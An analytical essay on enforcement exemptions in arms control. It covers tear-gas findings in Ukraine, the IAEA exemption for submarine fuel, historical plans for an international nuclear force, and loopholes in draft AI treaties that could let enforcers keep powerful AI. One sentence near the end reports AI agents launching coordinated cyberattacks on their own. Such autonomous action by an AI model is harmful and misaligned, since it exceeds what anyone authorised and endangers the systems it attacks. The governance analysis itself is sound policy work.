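A majority adopted the decision as an interpretation, not an amendment, so a government that voted against it may dispute its authority. The decision also does not provide for inspections of research on these drugs, many of which hospitals need.

### Tear gas in Ukrainian trenches

In Ukraine, by contrast, few would argue that tear gas in a front-line trench is law enforcement, but it has been harder to establish who put it there.

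OPCW (2024), the first OPCW report on the subject, covers an incident on 20 September 2024 near the village of Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region. Ukraine gave the visiting experts a grenade shell and two soil samples from a trench. The Moscow Times (2024) reports that the team confirmed the chain of custody, the record of who had held the samples and when. Laboratories found CS. A second visit, announced by OPCW (2025), covered three incidents in October 2024, all of which involved CS, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*. OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025) covers a fifth incident, on 28 February 2025 near Mariivka. TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted Russian diplomats acknowledging that this report also confirmed CS.

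None of these reports named a culprit. The OPCW had come to provide technical assistance, and its staff said their task "was never to look at where the grenades came from". Russia complained that even interviewing witnesses went beyond technical assistance. In July 2025 Ukraine (2025) asked the OPCW to help set up an independent body to identify those responsible.

Ukraine also investigated the Illinka incident, with the OPCW's help, and sent the results to the convention's members in November 2026. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) calls this the first investigation to link the CS to the Russian military. The investigators found a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel of a tear gas grenade falling on Ukrainian troops. Also in November, Ukraine named a Russian colonel as a suspect over orders to drop CS grenades, according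 to the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

*Ukraine’s own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the OPCW found Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards, while Russia's envoy called the Telegram post a fabrication. The OPCW's finding strengthens the case but does not independently establish who dropped the grenade. The location also points to Russian forces, since Ukrainian troops occupied the trench.

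Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases since 2022 in which Russian forces used riot control agents or other toxic chemicals, and that soldiers needed medical attention in about 3,000 of them. The OPCW's three reports cover only five incidents, so the total comes from Ukraine's own records. On 25 November, 34 countries and the EU called on Russia to stop, according to *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News. The report also mentions Western intelligence findings that Russian troops used the gas to force Ukrainians into the open and then shoot them, much as American forces had done in Vietnam.

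Russia denies using banned munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them. In July 2026 it gave the OPCW what it described as evidence of smoke grenades containing chloropicrin at Ukrainian positions, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper. The United States had accused Russia in 2024 of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War.

### Taking uranium out of inspection

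The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for nuclear material in peaceful programmes by checking records, taking measurements, and using seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved it. Paragraph 14 of its model agreement, INFCIRC/153, allows an exception for military uses other than explosives. VCDNP (2023), a report from a Vienna research centre, traces the paragraph to the committee that negotiated the agreement, which discussed naval propulsion as one such use.

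A government that wants to use the exception must first tell the agency about the activity. It must promise not to use the material in a nuclear explosive and confirm that the military use does not break an earlier promise to keep that material for peaceful purposes. The two sides then agree on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply, and on what the government will report. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

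While the fuel is in a naval reactor, the agency may be unable to verify that it stays out of weapons. Carlson thinks the treaty's negotiators did not adequately address this problem.

The gap exists because of military secrecy, since details of a submarine's reactor could help an enemy estimate its speed, endurance and noise. Nuclear propulsion does not in itself require an exemption, as Germany and Japan developed it for civilian ships in the 1960s and 1970s (Philippe, 2014). Philippe also mentions Iran's declared interest in naval nuclear programmes. Less trusted governments could use a precedent set by a trusted one.

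### Australia and Brazil in 2026

Australia plans to replace its six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones under AUKUS, its partnership with the United States and Britain. It would be the first country to use paragraph 14, which is Article 14 of its own safeguards agreement. The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, reported in *Agenda item 11* (2026) that the negotiations were continuing in June 2026. Topics included how to divide the new facilities into areas where inspectors can account for material going in and out. The agency has meanwhile visited relevant locations and taken environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work.

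By September the two sides had not reached agreement, according to the UK Foreign Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026). Once they do, the arrangement will go to the agency's Board of Governors for "appropriate action", a phrase that leaves unclear whether the Board could reject the arrangement. China has repeatedly put AUKUS on the Board's agenda, which the three partners call political interference.

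The partners' main assurance, in the UK Foreign Office's *Australia's naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), is that the arrangement "will not remove nuclear material from IAEA oversight". This is compatible with paragraph 14 if Australia accepts other checks in place of the usual ones. The partners have promised that the IAEA will be able to confirm that nobody has diverted declared material or misused a declared facility, and that Australia has no undeclared nuclear activities. Whether the IAEA can do so for fuel inside a submarine depends on details the partners have not published.

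Brazil is building its own submarine and reactor. In December 2021 it told the IAEA that it wanted to negotiate special procedures under Article 13 of the safeguards agreement it shares with Argentina, the two countries' joint inspection body and the IAEA (IAEA, 2024). Brazil (2022) says it submitted an initial proposal in May 2022. Talks were still under way in November 2025, when Japan's representative said they had accelerated (Shimizu, 2025, *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*). The IAEA was also regularly verifying design information.

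Construction has continued. Prensa Latina's *Lula defenderá a soberania em visita a centro nuclear brasileiro* (2026) reports that the reactor was being assembled in August 2026. Petronotícias' *A NUCLEP dá um passo a frente para a construção do submarino* reports that by September the manufacturer NUCLEP had finished its work on a test section of the hull, built to check the materials and welding before work on the real sections.

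The two programmes carry different risks. Australia would receive weapons-grade uranium but has no plant for enriching uranium or extracting it from used fuel, and says it will not build one. Brazil plans to use low-enriched uranium, which cannot make a bomb without further enrichment, but it has enrichment technology. In late 2025, South Korea became the third non-nuclear-weapon state to seek nuclear-powered submarines, according to *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation* (Rauf, 2026). Whatever the agency accepts from Australia and Brazil will probably influence its negotiation with South Korea.

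### How much uranium a submarine holds

A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

The fuel load of the AUKUS submarines is secret. A paper critical of the project, which the IAEA circulated to its members, projects a total of 4 tonnes of uranium enriched to between 93 and 97 per cent. If this covers all eight submarines, each reactor core would hold 500 kilograms. At 93 per cent enrichment, that is 465 kilograms of uranium-235, or 18.6 significant quantities. Another critical paper on the IAEA site gives a total of two or more tonnes. On the same assumptions, two tonnes would put about 9.3 significant quantities in each core.

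The paper with the higher estimate says the fuel would be enough for 160 nuclear devices. This figure matches 4 tonnes divided by 25 kilograms, which counts all the uranium as uranium-235. Allowing for the enrichment level reduces the total to about 149 to 155. This does not change the conclusion much, because a single submarine would still contain enough material for several bombs.

One significant quantity would be about 5 per cent of a core on the higher estimate and 11 per cent on the lower one. Inspectors could probably notice such a loss if they were free to measure the fuel, but the United States and Britain have strong reasons not to let them.

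### Design checks and sealed reactors

Inspectors verify a facility's design by comparing the plans with the actual construction. They can look for undeclared rooms, unexpected routes for moving fuel, or equipment that the declared process doesn't need. This works best during construction, before walls and machinery block the view. It can show that a shipyard has no obvious means of processing fuel, but not what its owner will do there ten years later, so inspectors have to return.

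The AUKUS partners plan to supply Australia with complete, welded reactor units that need no refuelling during the submarine's life. To remove the fuel, Australia would have to cut into the submarine and the reactor, using heavy equipment and radiation protection. The work would put the submarine out of service, and satellites or allied crews might notice. Australia would then need a chemical plant to turn the fuel into metal for a weapon. These obstacles make it very difficult to divert the fuel quickly and secretly.

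Unless inspectors can measure the uranium in a sealed unit without revealing the unit's design, they must trust the supplier's declaration of how much it held on arrival. An intact seal shows that nobody has opened the unit, but inspectors need access to the submarine to check the seal. The agency usually aims to detect the diversion of used highly enriched fuel within three months, about as long as a submarine may spend on patrol. The fuel remains a concern after the submarine retires because it still contains highly enriched uranium and Australia has agreed to store and dispose of it.

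*The Nonproliferation and Disarmament Challenges of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* proposes ruling out highly enriched fuel for future naval reactors in non-nuclear-weapon states. It also recommends clearer rules on when safeguards stop and restart, with extra checks to limit how much uranium is outside them. Low-enriched fuel would make diversion slower and less useful. Clearer rules would help with any fuel, because without them a country could withdraw uranium from safeguards years before a submarine needed it.

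### What made violations easier to identify

Physical evidence was most useful when the setting ruled out a lawful explanation. CS in a front-line trench shows a violation whatever the person who dropped it intended. The opioids in the Moscow theatre in 2002 did not settle whether there was a violation, because the same facts were consistent with a police rescue. The 2021 decision made such cases clearer by basing the judgment on the chemical and how it was spread instead of on its purpose.

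A numerical limit like the one-tonne ceiling should be even clearer, because a state with 1.2 tonnes of VX has broken the rules whatever its reasons. But no government is publicly known to have been caught exceeding the ceiling, so its usefulness for catching violators is largely untested. Declarations and repeated inspections probably discourage cheating at known facilities more than they expose it elsewhere.

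Diverted submarine fuel would be the hardest violation to identify. It would leave no injured soldiers or contaminated soil, and paragraph 14 allows the uranium to be absent from ordinary inspection. Inspectors have their best chance of detecting a diversion before the fuel enters the submarine and after it comes out, when they may still be able to compare the two amounts, allowing for what the reactor has consumed.

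## Plans for an international force that keeps the weapons it polices

Governments hold or control all the retained capabilities described so far, from the smallpox virus in Atlanta to the fuel for Australia's submarines. Since the 1940s, officials and scholars have proposed giving the most dangerous items to an international body, so that no single government could use an exemption for its own ends. Nobody has ever built such a body, so neither the plans nor the objections to them are evidence of how an international force would perform.

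### An international owner for atomic plants

In January 1946 the US government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, how the world might control atomic energy. Most of the ideas came from a board of advisers led by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency, and especially from Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the first bombs. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, published that March, rejected a simple ban on bombs enforced by inspectors. If each country ran its own uranium mines and reactors, inspectors would have to track all the material and guess what the managers intended. Governments would also stay rivals, since each would want to be ready in case another broke its word.

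The advisers wanted an Atomic Development Authority to own or manage the dangerous work itself, including uranium mining and the production of material for bombs. Countries could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. Violations would then be easier to recognise, because any uranium enrichment plant outside the authority's control would be illegal, whatever its purpose. Under a general purpose criterion, an inspector who found such a plant would have to ask what it was for.

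The line between safe and dangerous work was less firm than the advisers hoped. They expected countries to run power stations on "denatured" fuel, mixed to be hard to use in a bomb. This works fairly well for uranium, but nearly any mixture of plutonium can be made to explode.

The authority's plants were also vulnerable to the countries that hosted them, which could send in soldiers at any time. The advisers proposed spreading the plants and stocks among several countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would alert the others, which could then take over the plants on theirs.

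Suppose five countries each host a plant that can make one bomb a month. One country seizes its plant, and the other four seize theirs two months later. After four months, the first country has four bombs and the others have two each, or eight in total. The first country's lead over any single rival never exceeds two bombs, however long the race lasts. Dispersing the plants therefore protects well against a long race, but for two months only one country has any bombs. Whether that matters depends on what a government could achieve with one or two bombs.

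### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. The Baruch Plan of 14 June 1946 kept the international authority and the dispersed plants. It also gave the authority the sole right to research atomic explosives, on the grounds that it could not recognise secret bomb work unless it knew more about bombs than anyone else. This gave an international body an enforcement exemption for verification.

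Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape them. Acheson thought this addition unhelpful because punishing a great power would mean war, and a rule about voting would not make other governments more willing to fight. The plan also provided no international force to enforce the penalties.

The United States, which then had about nine bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first sign a ban on making and using atomic weapons, then destroy existing ones within three months after it took effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and a committee would work out international controls. The Soviet Union also refused to give up the veto and regarded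 foreign ownership of its atomic industry as interference in its internal affairs.

Each country proposed a sequence of steps that put most of the risk on the other. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to surveys and stopped its bomb project while the United States was still armed. If the arrangement had then collapsed, the Americans would have kept their bombs and gained information about Soviet targets. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Truman told Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm against it.

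In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the main American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. A better sequence of steps might not have saved it, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, which Soviet scientists tested in 1949.

### Bombs for the United Nations

Baruch's authority would have studied bombs without keeping an arsenal, but others wanted an international body to have one. *Atoms for Police* (Musto, 2020) traces the idea to May 1944, more than a year before the first atomic test, when James Conant, a senior administrator of the American bomb project, wrote a private note. He proposed that an international commission keep an arsenal in Canada, with an air force and 10,000 men to protect it. Under his plan, if members of the commission tried to take the arsenal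 for their own country, the guards could bomb that country, even if it was the United States or Canada. By October 1945 Conant had doubts, and he told the lawyer Grenville Clark that some ideology or leader might capture the small group in charge, and that one would want the force to have only enough bombs "to destroy a few cities".

In November 1945, Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota who had helped negotiate the UN Charter, publicly proposed a UN air force with five bomber squadrons and ten fighter squadrons at five bases around the world. The United States would give each bomber squadron five atomic bombs, 25 in all, and production would then stop everywhere. The crews would be volunteers, with no more than a fifth from any one country, and a tax on international travel would pay for them.

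Stassen mainly argued that a complete ban would reward cheating, because even a small country with a few secret bombs could threaten the great powers without facing a comparable risk. If an international force kept bombs at five distant bases, that country could not hope to destroy all five in one surprise attack.

The chemist Harold Urey, who had also worked on the bomb project, replied that atomic bombs were useless for policing. He argued that if the US government broke the ban, a UN attack on its factories would kill many innocent people and unite the country against the United Nations. Urey said he would rather face police officers with sidearms who could arrest him for making a bomb than aircraft that threatened his whole city for the same offence.

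The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, had set out different objections in a secret memorandum three days before Stassen's speech. A great power could use its veto to protect a small aggressor or to block action against itself. In the second case, nobody would have the legal authority to use the bombs. Attlee also wanted Britain to have its own bombs. The Truman administration rejected Stassen's plan too, partly to preserve the American monopoly.

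Stassen tried again in 1956 as President Dwight Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, this time with a plan that let the nuclear powers keep their own arsenals as well. State Department officials worried that the UN's Military Staff Committee, whose chairmanship rotated every month, might put American nuclear forces "under Russian, French, British, or Chinese direction". Two years later Duncan Sandys, the British defence minister, privately suggested a World Peace Authority that would be stronger than any disarmed nation and might make its nuclear weapons in its own factories. The Eisenhower administration did not take up either idea.

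### The Peace Force of 1962

By the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both proposing general and complete disarmament, under which states would give up nearly all their weapons. The US government pamphlet *Freedom From War* (1961) argued that nations were unlikely to give up their means of self-protection unless something else could protect them, and proposed a United Nations Peace Force for that purpose.

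The American treaty outline of April 1962, printed in the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962), had three stages. In the first three years, the main powers would cut their major weapons by 30 per cent. Over the next three, they would halve what remained, and the Peace Force would be formed. In the last stage, states would keep only non-nuclear arms for maintaining order at home, while the Peace Force grew until "no state could challenge it".

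This sequence left much of the danger until the end. After six years the United States and the Soviet Union would still have 35 per cent of their original major weapons, about a million troops each, and a registered stock of nuclear weapons. During the third stage, a still-new international force would have to become stronger than either of them. Both countries would therefore have to give up their power to refuse just when the force became able to compel them. If either objected that the conditions for moving to the third stage had not been met, the dispute would eventually go to the Security Council, where both had a veto.

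The outline also contained an enforcement exemption. States would halt all development, production and testing of weapons, "subject to agreed arrangements in support of the United Nations Peace Force". Negotiators would settle the force's size, command, location, equipment and financing in a separate agreement during the first stage. Lincoln Bloomfield's *Foreword* (1963) to a collection of studies on international forces describes the proposal as limited world government under another name. Bloomfield, a political scientist, suspected that its sponsors had not fully understood its implications. He warned that the choice of commanders and bases might decide whether one country could seize control of the force.

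The drafters left open whether the Peace Force would have nuclear weapons, which Musto says was deliberate. An earlier draft called for destroying all weapons of mass destruction, but Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the UN, asked to have the phrase removed in case the force needed some. At the disarmament talks in Geneva, the American delegate Arthur Dean said that a force without nuclear weapons would keep the mice in their cages while the lions roamed free. He asked what would happen if an irresponsible group kept or secretly made nuclear weapons after everyone else had destroyed theirs.

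Soviet officials answered that nothing could guarantee such a force would serve peace rather than the expansion of some group of states. They pointed to the UN operation in the Congo, which they blamed for the overthrow and murder of the country's prime minister, Patrice Lumumba. The charge was partly propaganda, but the worry behind it was reasonable. The United States and its allies had much more influence in the UN than the Soviet Union did, and they could have gained control of a UN arsenal. Canada, an American ally, admitted that the West was open to the criticism that it wanted to keep the nuclear threat indefinitely.

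Under the Soviet alternative, described in United Nations minutes of a disarmament debate, the Security Council would have called on the police or militia units that states kept after disarming. These units would have posed little danger to a great power, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed their use. For the same reasons, they could not have stopped a great power from rearming. A United Nations report dates the Soviet draft treaty to 15 March 1962, about a month before the American outline, and the two governments never reconciled the two proposals. President John F. Kennedy's administration also faced opposition at home, and it abandoned the idea of a nuclear-armed force.

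### Clark and Sohn's rules against capture

Grenville Clark, who had received Conant's letter in 1945, and Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor, later wrote the most detailed plan for a world force. Their book *World Peace Through World Law*, first published in 1958, proposed a rewritten UN Charter, complete national disarmament and a standing force of 200,000 to 600,000 people. The force would not normally have nuclear weapons. A separate UN nuclear authority would keep a stock, which the force could use only with high-level political approval and only against a state that had used nuclear weapons or was about to.

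Clark and Sohn tried to prevent any large country from taking control of the force. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965), a study commissioned by the US disarmament agency, summarises their rules. No country could supply more than 3 per cent of the personnel. The twelve most populous countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China and India, could not supply top commanders or host bases. Sohn later suggested islands such as Iceland, Malta and Ceylon for the bases, and a committee of five or seven people to command the force, preferably all from small countries.

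Under these limits, the twelve largest countries together could have supplied at most 36 per cent of the force, leaving at least 64 per cent to the rest of the world. The study objects that this would suddenly have made militarily weak countries important and strong ones unimportant, and that there was no evidence the strong ones would agree. It also finds no evidence that officers from small countries would be more impartial, or that a committee could command an army.

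The study is right that nationality is a poor guide to impartiality, but its criticism partly misses a more modest use of the rules. An officer who wanted to turn the force over to a great power would have needed help from colleagues of many nationalities, and each additional conspirator would have made exposure more likely.

### What the force could threaten

Even a force stronger than any state would need a way to make a great power obey. Thomas Schelling's *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963) considers how such a force would deal with industrial countries that once had nuclear weapons. Schelling did not expect anyone to find an ideal strategy for the force, since the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had trouble finding one for themselves.

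Suppose inspectors discover that a disarmed great power has begun to build bombs. The force could threaten the country's cities with nuclear attack, but its government might doubt that an international council would kill a million people over a few kilograms of plutonium. If the council waits for a more serious offence, the violator may have bombs by then. In earlier work, Schelling asked whether a world authority would be stuck with a threat of massive retaliation that nobody believed, and whether its members could agree to carry it out over a series of small violations. NATO faced both problems in the 1950s, although its members had a common enemy.

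More limited threats would be more credible but harder to carry out. Bombing the illegal plant would work only if the force knew where it was, and the violator could then build another. A blockade would give the violator time to finish its weapons. Occupying the country would be the surest way to stop the work, but it could take an enormous army, even against people who had only police weapons. The force would also have to raise that army from other countries, some of which might be friendly to the violator.

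The force could be stationed in advance inside the larger industrial countries. *Character and Mission* attributes this idea to Schelling and finds it much more practical than Clark and Sohn's islands. Troops near a suspicious factory could occupy it within hours, before the country could arm itself. However, the host could surround them just as quickly, and seizing any nuclear weapons at their base would be the fastest route to breakout in a disarmed world.

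A government could weaken the force without attacking it, by calling its own soldiers home, refusing to deliver fuel and spare parts, or spreading the illegal work among so many sites that no single one seemed worth a war. *Character and Mission* concludes that a force no state could challenge would need to control its own facilities and supplies, so that no state could cripple it by withholding them. The force would then have much of the industry of a great power, in addition to the weapons it keeps.

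To prepare for these cases, the force would also have to write plans for war against its largest contributors. Schelling notes that political sensitivities make it much harder for NATO to acknowledge certain contingencies and plan for them. A world force would have the same difficulty with nearly every plan it wrote. Governments would compete to influence the plans, because a force that prepared to occupy one country and had no plan for another would already favor one side. *Character and Mission* cites Schelling's conclusion that the choice of strategy would become a central concern of world politics. The great powers would continue their struggle inside the force's headquarters.

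The strength to confront great powers would also be of limited use in smaller conflicts, since nuclear weapons would not help a UN commander in a civil war. Bloomfield's *International Force in a Disarming—but Revolutionary—World* (1963) argues that disarmament planners had focused on deliberate violations by a superpower and neglected civil wars, foreign-backed revolts and the collapse of order in small states.

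### Conventional force and the power to rearm

Some supporters of nuclear disarmament think an international nuclear force would be unnecessary. Alex Bollfrass, who worked on a disarmament project at the Stimson Center in Washington, wrote *Freezer Burn, Part II* (2009) in reply to Schelling's essay of that year on a world without nuclear weapons. He argues that countries would have disarmed only after agreeing on a swift conventional response to violations. He also thinks a handful of bombs would be less useful than Schelling supposes, because wars end when armies are beaten, and a few bombs could destroy cities but would do little against an army.

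The argument about armies is only partly convincing. A government with the world's only three bombs might not be able to conquer its neighbour, but it could still deter others from intervening while it built more. The conventional response also needs somebody strong enough to carry it out. A coalition of large countries could manage it against a small one, but acting against Russia or the United States would mean invading a very large country before its factories produced a bomb, much the same problem Schelling's international force would have faced.

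Bollfrass argues more convincingly that governments able to abolish nuclear weapons would probably be on much better terms than they are today, so an ordinary crisis would be less likely to start a race for the bomb. However, the safety of the disarmed world would then depend on relations staying good. The founders of the United Nations expected the wartime allies to keep the peace together, but their cooperation broke down within a few years.

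The writer Jonathan Schell proposed another substitute for a central force in his 1984 book *The Abolition*. Each nuclear power would destroy its weapons but openly keep the factories and knowledge needed to rebuild them, so that any state tempted to cheat would know that others could soon rearm too. No central force would be needed, and there would be no arsenal for anyone to capture.

Schelling argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1962 that a disarmed world's stability would depend on how much a country gained by rearming first. If a head start of a few weeks brought no decisive advantage, governments could safely wait. He was more pessimistic by 2009, when he warned of hair-trigger plans to rebuild weapons. In a passage quoted by the magazine First Things (2009), he wrote that "whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt". The first country to finish a bomb might use it to wreck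 its rival's factories and demand surrender, while building more.

The stability of Schell's arrangement depends largely on how many weapons factories each country has and how well they are protected. If each country has many well-protected sites, an attacker with two bombs cannot stop its rivals from catching up, and the arrangement could be fairly stable. If each has one large plant whose location everyone knows, the temptation to strike first is strong. But well-protected sites are also harder to inspect, which makes secret rearmament easier.

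### How strong, commanded by whom, restrained by what

The designers of these plans left three questions unsettled, which a single international AI project would also face.

A force must be strong enough to defeat what a violator could build before anyone stopped it, as well as what the violator already has. In simple terms, it must be able to defeat *V* + *r* × (*d* + *c*), where *V* is what the state was allowed to keep, *r* is how fast it can rearm, *d* is how long inspectors take to notice, and *c* is how long the commanders take to decide and act. Suppose a state starts with no bombs and can make two a month, and inspectors take three months to notice. The force will face eight bombs if the commanders take one month to act, and 14 if they take four. Better inspection therefore reduces the strength the force needs, and slow command increases it.

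Each proposed command arrangement gave up either speed or independence. A single commander can act quickly but could also seize power. The retired American general George Fielding Eliot objected in 1945 that the officers of Stassen's force of about 5,000 men "would be the real masters of our future". A committee is harder to capture but slower to decide. A veto protects the great powers from the force, even when they break the rules. Schelling did not settle who would command his force, and even mentioned the Roman senate's practice of appointing two generals who commanded on alternate days.

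Formal command also means little if the troops do not obey. Soldiers of many nationalities serve together in the French Foreign Legion, but *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* points out that the Legion has French officers, French discipline and the prospect of French citizenship. A world force would have no country behind it. According to a 1963 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the main obstacle would probably be the lack of agreement on whom everyone could trust to run it.

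Restraint is the hardest of the three to combine with the others. Dispersal is the most common device, but it works differently for plants and for finished bombs. A country that seizes a plant must still make its weapons, while one that seized a base in Stassen's plan would have had five bombs immediately. If each base had an independent 2 per cent chance of being seized in a given year, a force with a single base, like Conant's, would have a 2 per cent chance of losing its whole arsenal that year. With five bases, losing everything would be very unlikely, but the chance of losing at least one base would rise to nearly 10 per cent.

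Clark and Sohn's separation of the nuclear stock from the troops is more promising, because mutineers would need both organisations to use the weapons. The separation would also make the weapons slower to use, which increases *c*, and it would fail if one government gained influence over both organisations.

The only check from outside the force would be the states themselves. A coalition could still challenge a force that no single state could, if its members had kept some weapons or could rebuild them in time. But the force would exist to prevent such rearmament, and the better it did its job, the less anyone could do if it abused its power.

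## What proposed AI agreements would allow to continue

The planners of an international nuclear force argued about what the force should keep, but most proposals to halt advanced AI contain little about which AI systems enforcers could use. The proposals concentrate on what everyone else would give up.

### Three things a ban might keep

Inspectors could keep limited AI tools for verification, for example to search satellite images for undeclared data centres or to flag factories that draw more electricity than their stated business needs. A small model trained for one task could do much of this work within the limits that apply to everyone. Such a model would not be a retained enforcement AI, because that term covers only systems that exceed those limits.

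Enforcers might also want an AI that could disrupt a violator's project or defend against a violator's AI. It could, for example, break into a hidden data centre's computers or repair weaknesses in a power grid before a hostile AI exploited them. An AI kept above the common limits for these jobs is the clearest case of a retained enforcement AI.

Governments could also authorise one project to keep working on models at or beyond the level of the most capable existing ones. If the project only does medical or safety research, its models are a retained capability but not a retained enforcement AI. They become retained enforcement AI as soon as their holders keep them to detect, stop or defend against violations. The holders would not have to build anything new, because a general-purpose model that can write software can usually also look for ways to break into it. Only the holder's purpose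 would separate one use from the other, as with germs in a defence laboratory.

### Training limits in the MIRI draft

MIRI's draft treaty is the most detailed of these proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress towards ASI, possibly for decades. Those two countries would form the first Executive Council, which would act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would run the controls under a Director-General appointed by the council, and either country could veto its decisions.

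The draft prohibits new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to show officials its code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Existing models could receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training.

The draft measures computing power in H100s, a type of NVIDIA chip. Anyone could keep up to 16 of them, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Sixteen chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ in under three hours, so the ban depends on inspectors always knowing what the large clusters are doing. Scher and colleagues accept that not destroying the chips makes breakout faster, but they expect strong verification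 and political will to compensate.

Existing models would also stay in use. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running these models would probably not do much to bring ASI closer. They warned that once more dangerous models existed, an agreement would have to control their use as well as their training. Their judgment about running existing models looks much weaker in late 2026. In September, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described to the UN Security Council AI agents from leading companies that had launched coordinated cyberattacks on their own.

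### Exceptions for activities deemed safe

Article IV lets the technical body authorise exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, "safety evaluations" and anything else the Director-General considers safe. Training runs for these purposes may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under the body's oversight, and the draft sets no upper limit for them.

No article mentions an AI for enforcement, but the exemptions could allow one. Suppose the coalition wants a model to detect hidden training runs from network traffic, and training it takes more than 10²⁴ FLOP. If the Director-General deemed the work safe and neither the United States nor China vetoed it, the technical body could supervise a training run forbidden to everyone else. Article II presumes that unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build ASI, but that presumption would not apply to an authorised run.

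Other parts of the text count against such a broad reading. The named examples are mostly civilian and narrow, and lawyers often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it. MIRI's own summary gives narrow safety and medical purposes as examples. Article I bans ASI whoever authorises it, and Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable. A specialised tool for finding weaknesses in software would therefore fit the exception far more easily than a general model close to superintelligence. Still, inspectors who had seized an illegal model might argue that they needed one of similar ability to test it, and that "safety evaluations" covered this use.

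The Director-General could also change the training limits at once if waiting would create a security risk, but after 30 days the change would need the council's approval. MIRI presents this power as a way to keep up with technical progress, which implies lowering the limits, but the article does not rule out raising them. In 30 days, 100,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, or 260 times the normal limit. But a higher limit would apply to every member, so it would be closer to a temporary suspension of the ban than to an exemption for an enforcer.

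### Different inspection for sensitive data centres

Article VII requires continuous checks on how operators use every large cluster of chips. The methods may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use, and rerunning a declared computation to check its result. Sites that matter to national security could rely more on automated instruments and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues expect some armies and intelligence agencies to want no monitoring at all, and admit that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair.

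The training limits would still apply to these data centres, and operators would have to switch off any AI hardware whose use the technical body could not verify. On paper this is stricter than the nuclear rule, which allows submarine fuel to leave inspection. In practice the body would have to tell the American or Chinese military to shut down a classified data centre, and either government could veto the decision. A state would probably also choose a sensitive site to run any AI it used for cyber operations, and the reduced access there would make an illegal enforcement AI harder to find.

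### Cyber and military action

Article XII allows members to use force against anyone working towards ASI in breach of the agreement, including countries that never joined. These "Protective Actions" include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, members should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state that acts must publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and it may not use the action as a pretext for conquest or regime change. The Executive Council would review each action. Because the council works by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

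The article lists what states may do but not the tools they may use. It does not grant anyone a more powerful AI, but it also does not stop states from using any lawful AI for sabotage. The best lawful AI might well be a model trained before the agreement took effect. If its owner had never released it, nobody else could have a copy, and the training limits would stop others from training one as capable. The cut-off date would then work rather like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government that used such a model to police the ban would in effect have a retained enforcement AI, even though no article granted it one.

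MIRI's governance team, which supports the draft, accepts in a post on countries outside the agreement that one of them might develop a more capable model than any member has. The team proposes denying such countries chips, watching them closely and disrupting their projects early. It also warns that members who doubt they can stop a project may abandon the agreement and join the race. Scher and colleagues similarly foresee leaders weighing the danger of a secret project against the danger of building ASI themselves. If early disruption failed, the ban would therefore probably end. The prospect of sabotage may also deter a government from starting a project.

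### One laboratory above the limit

In an earlier plan, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single international facility for advanced AI, openly exempt from a limit that would apply to everyone else. Member states would ban all other training above 10²⁴ FLOP, mainly by making cloud-computing companies enforce the limit. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans across most kinds of intellectual work.

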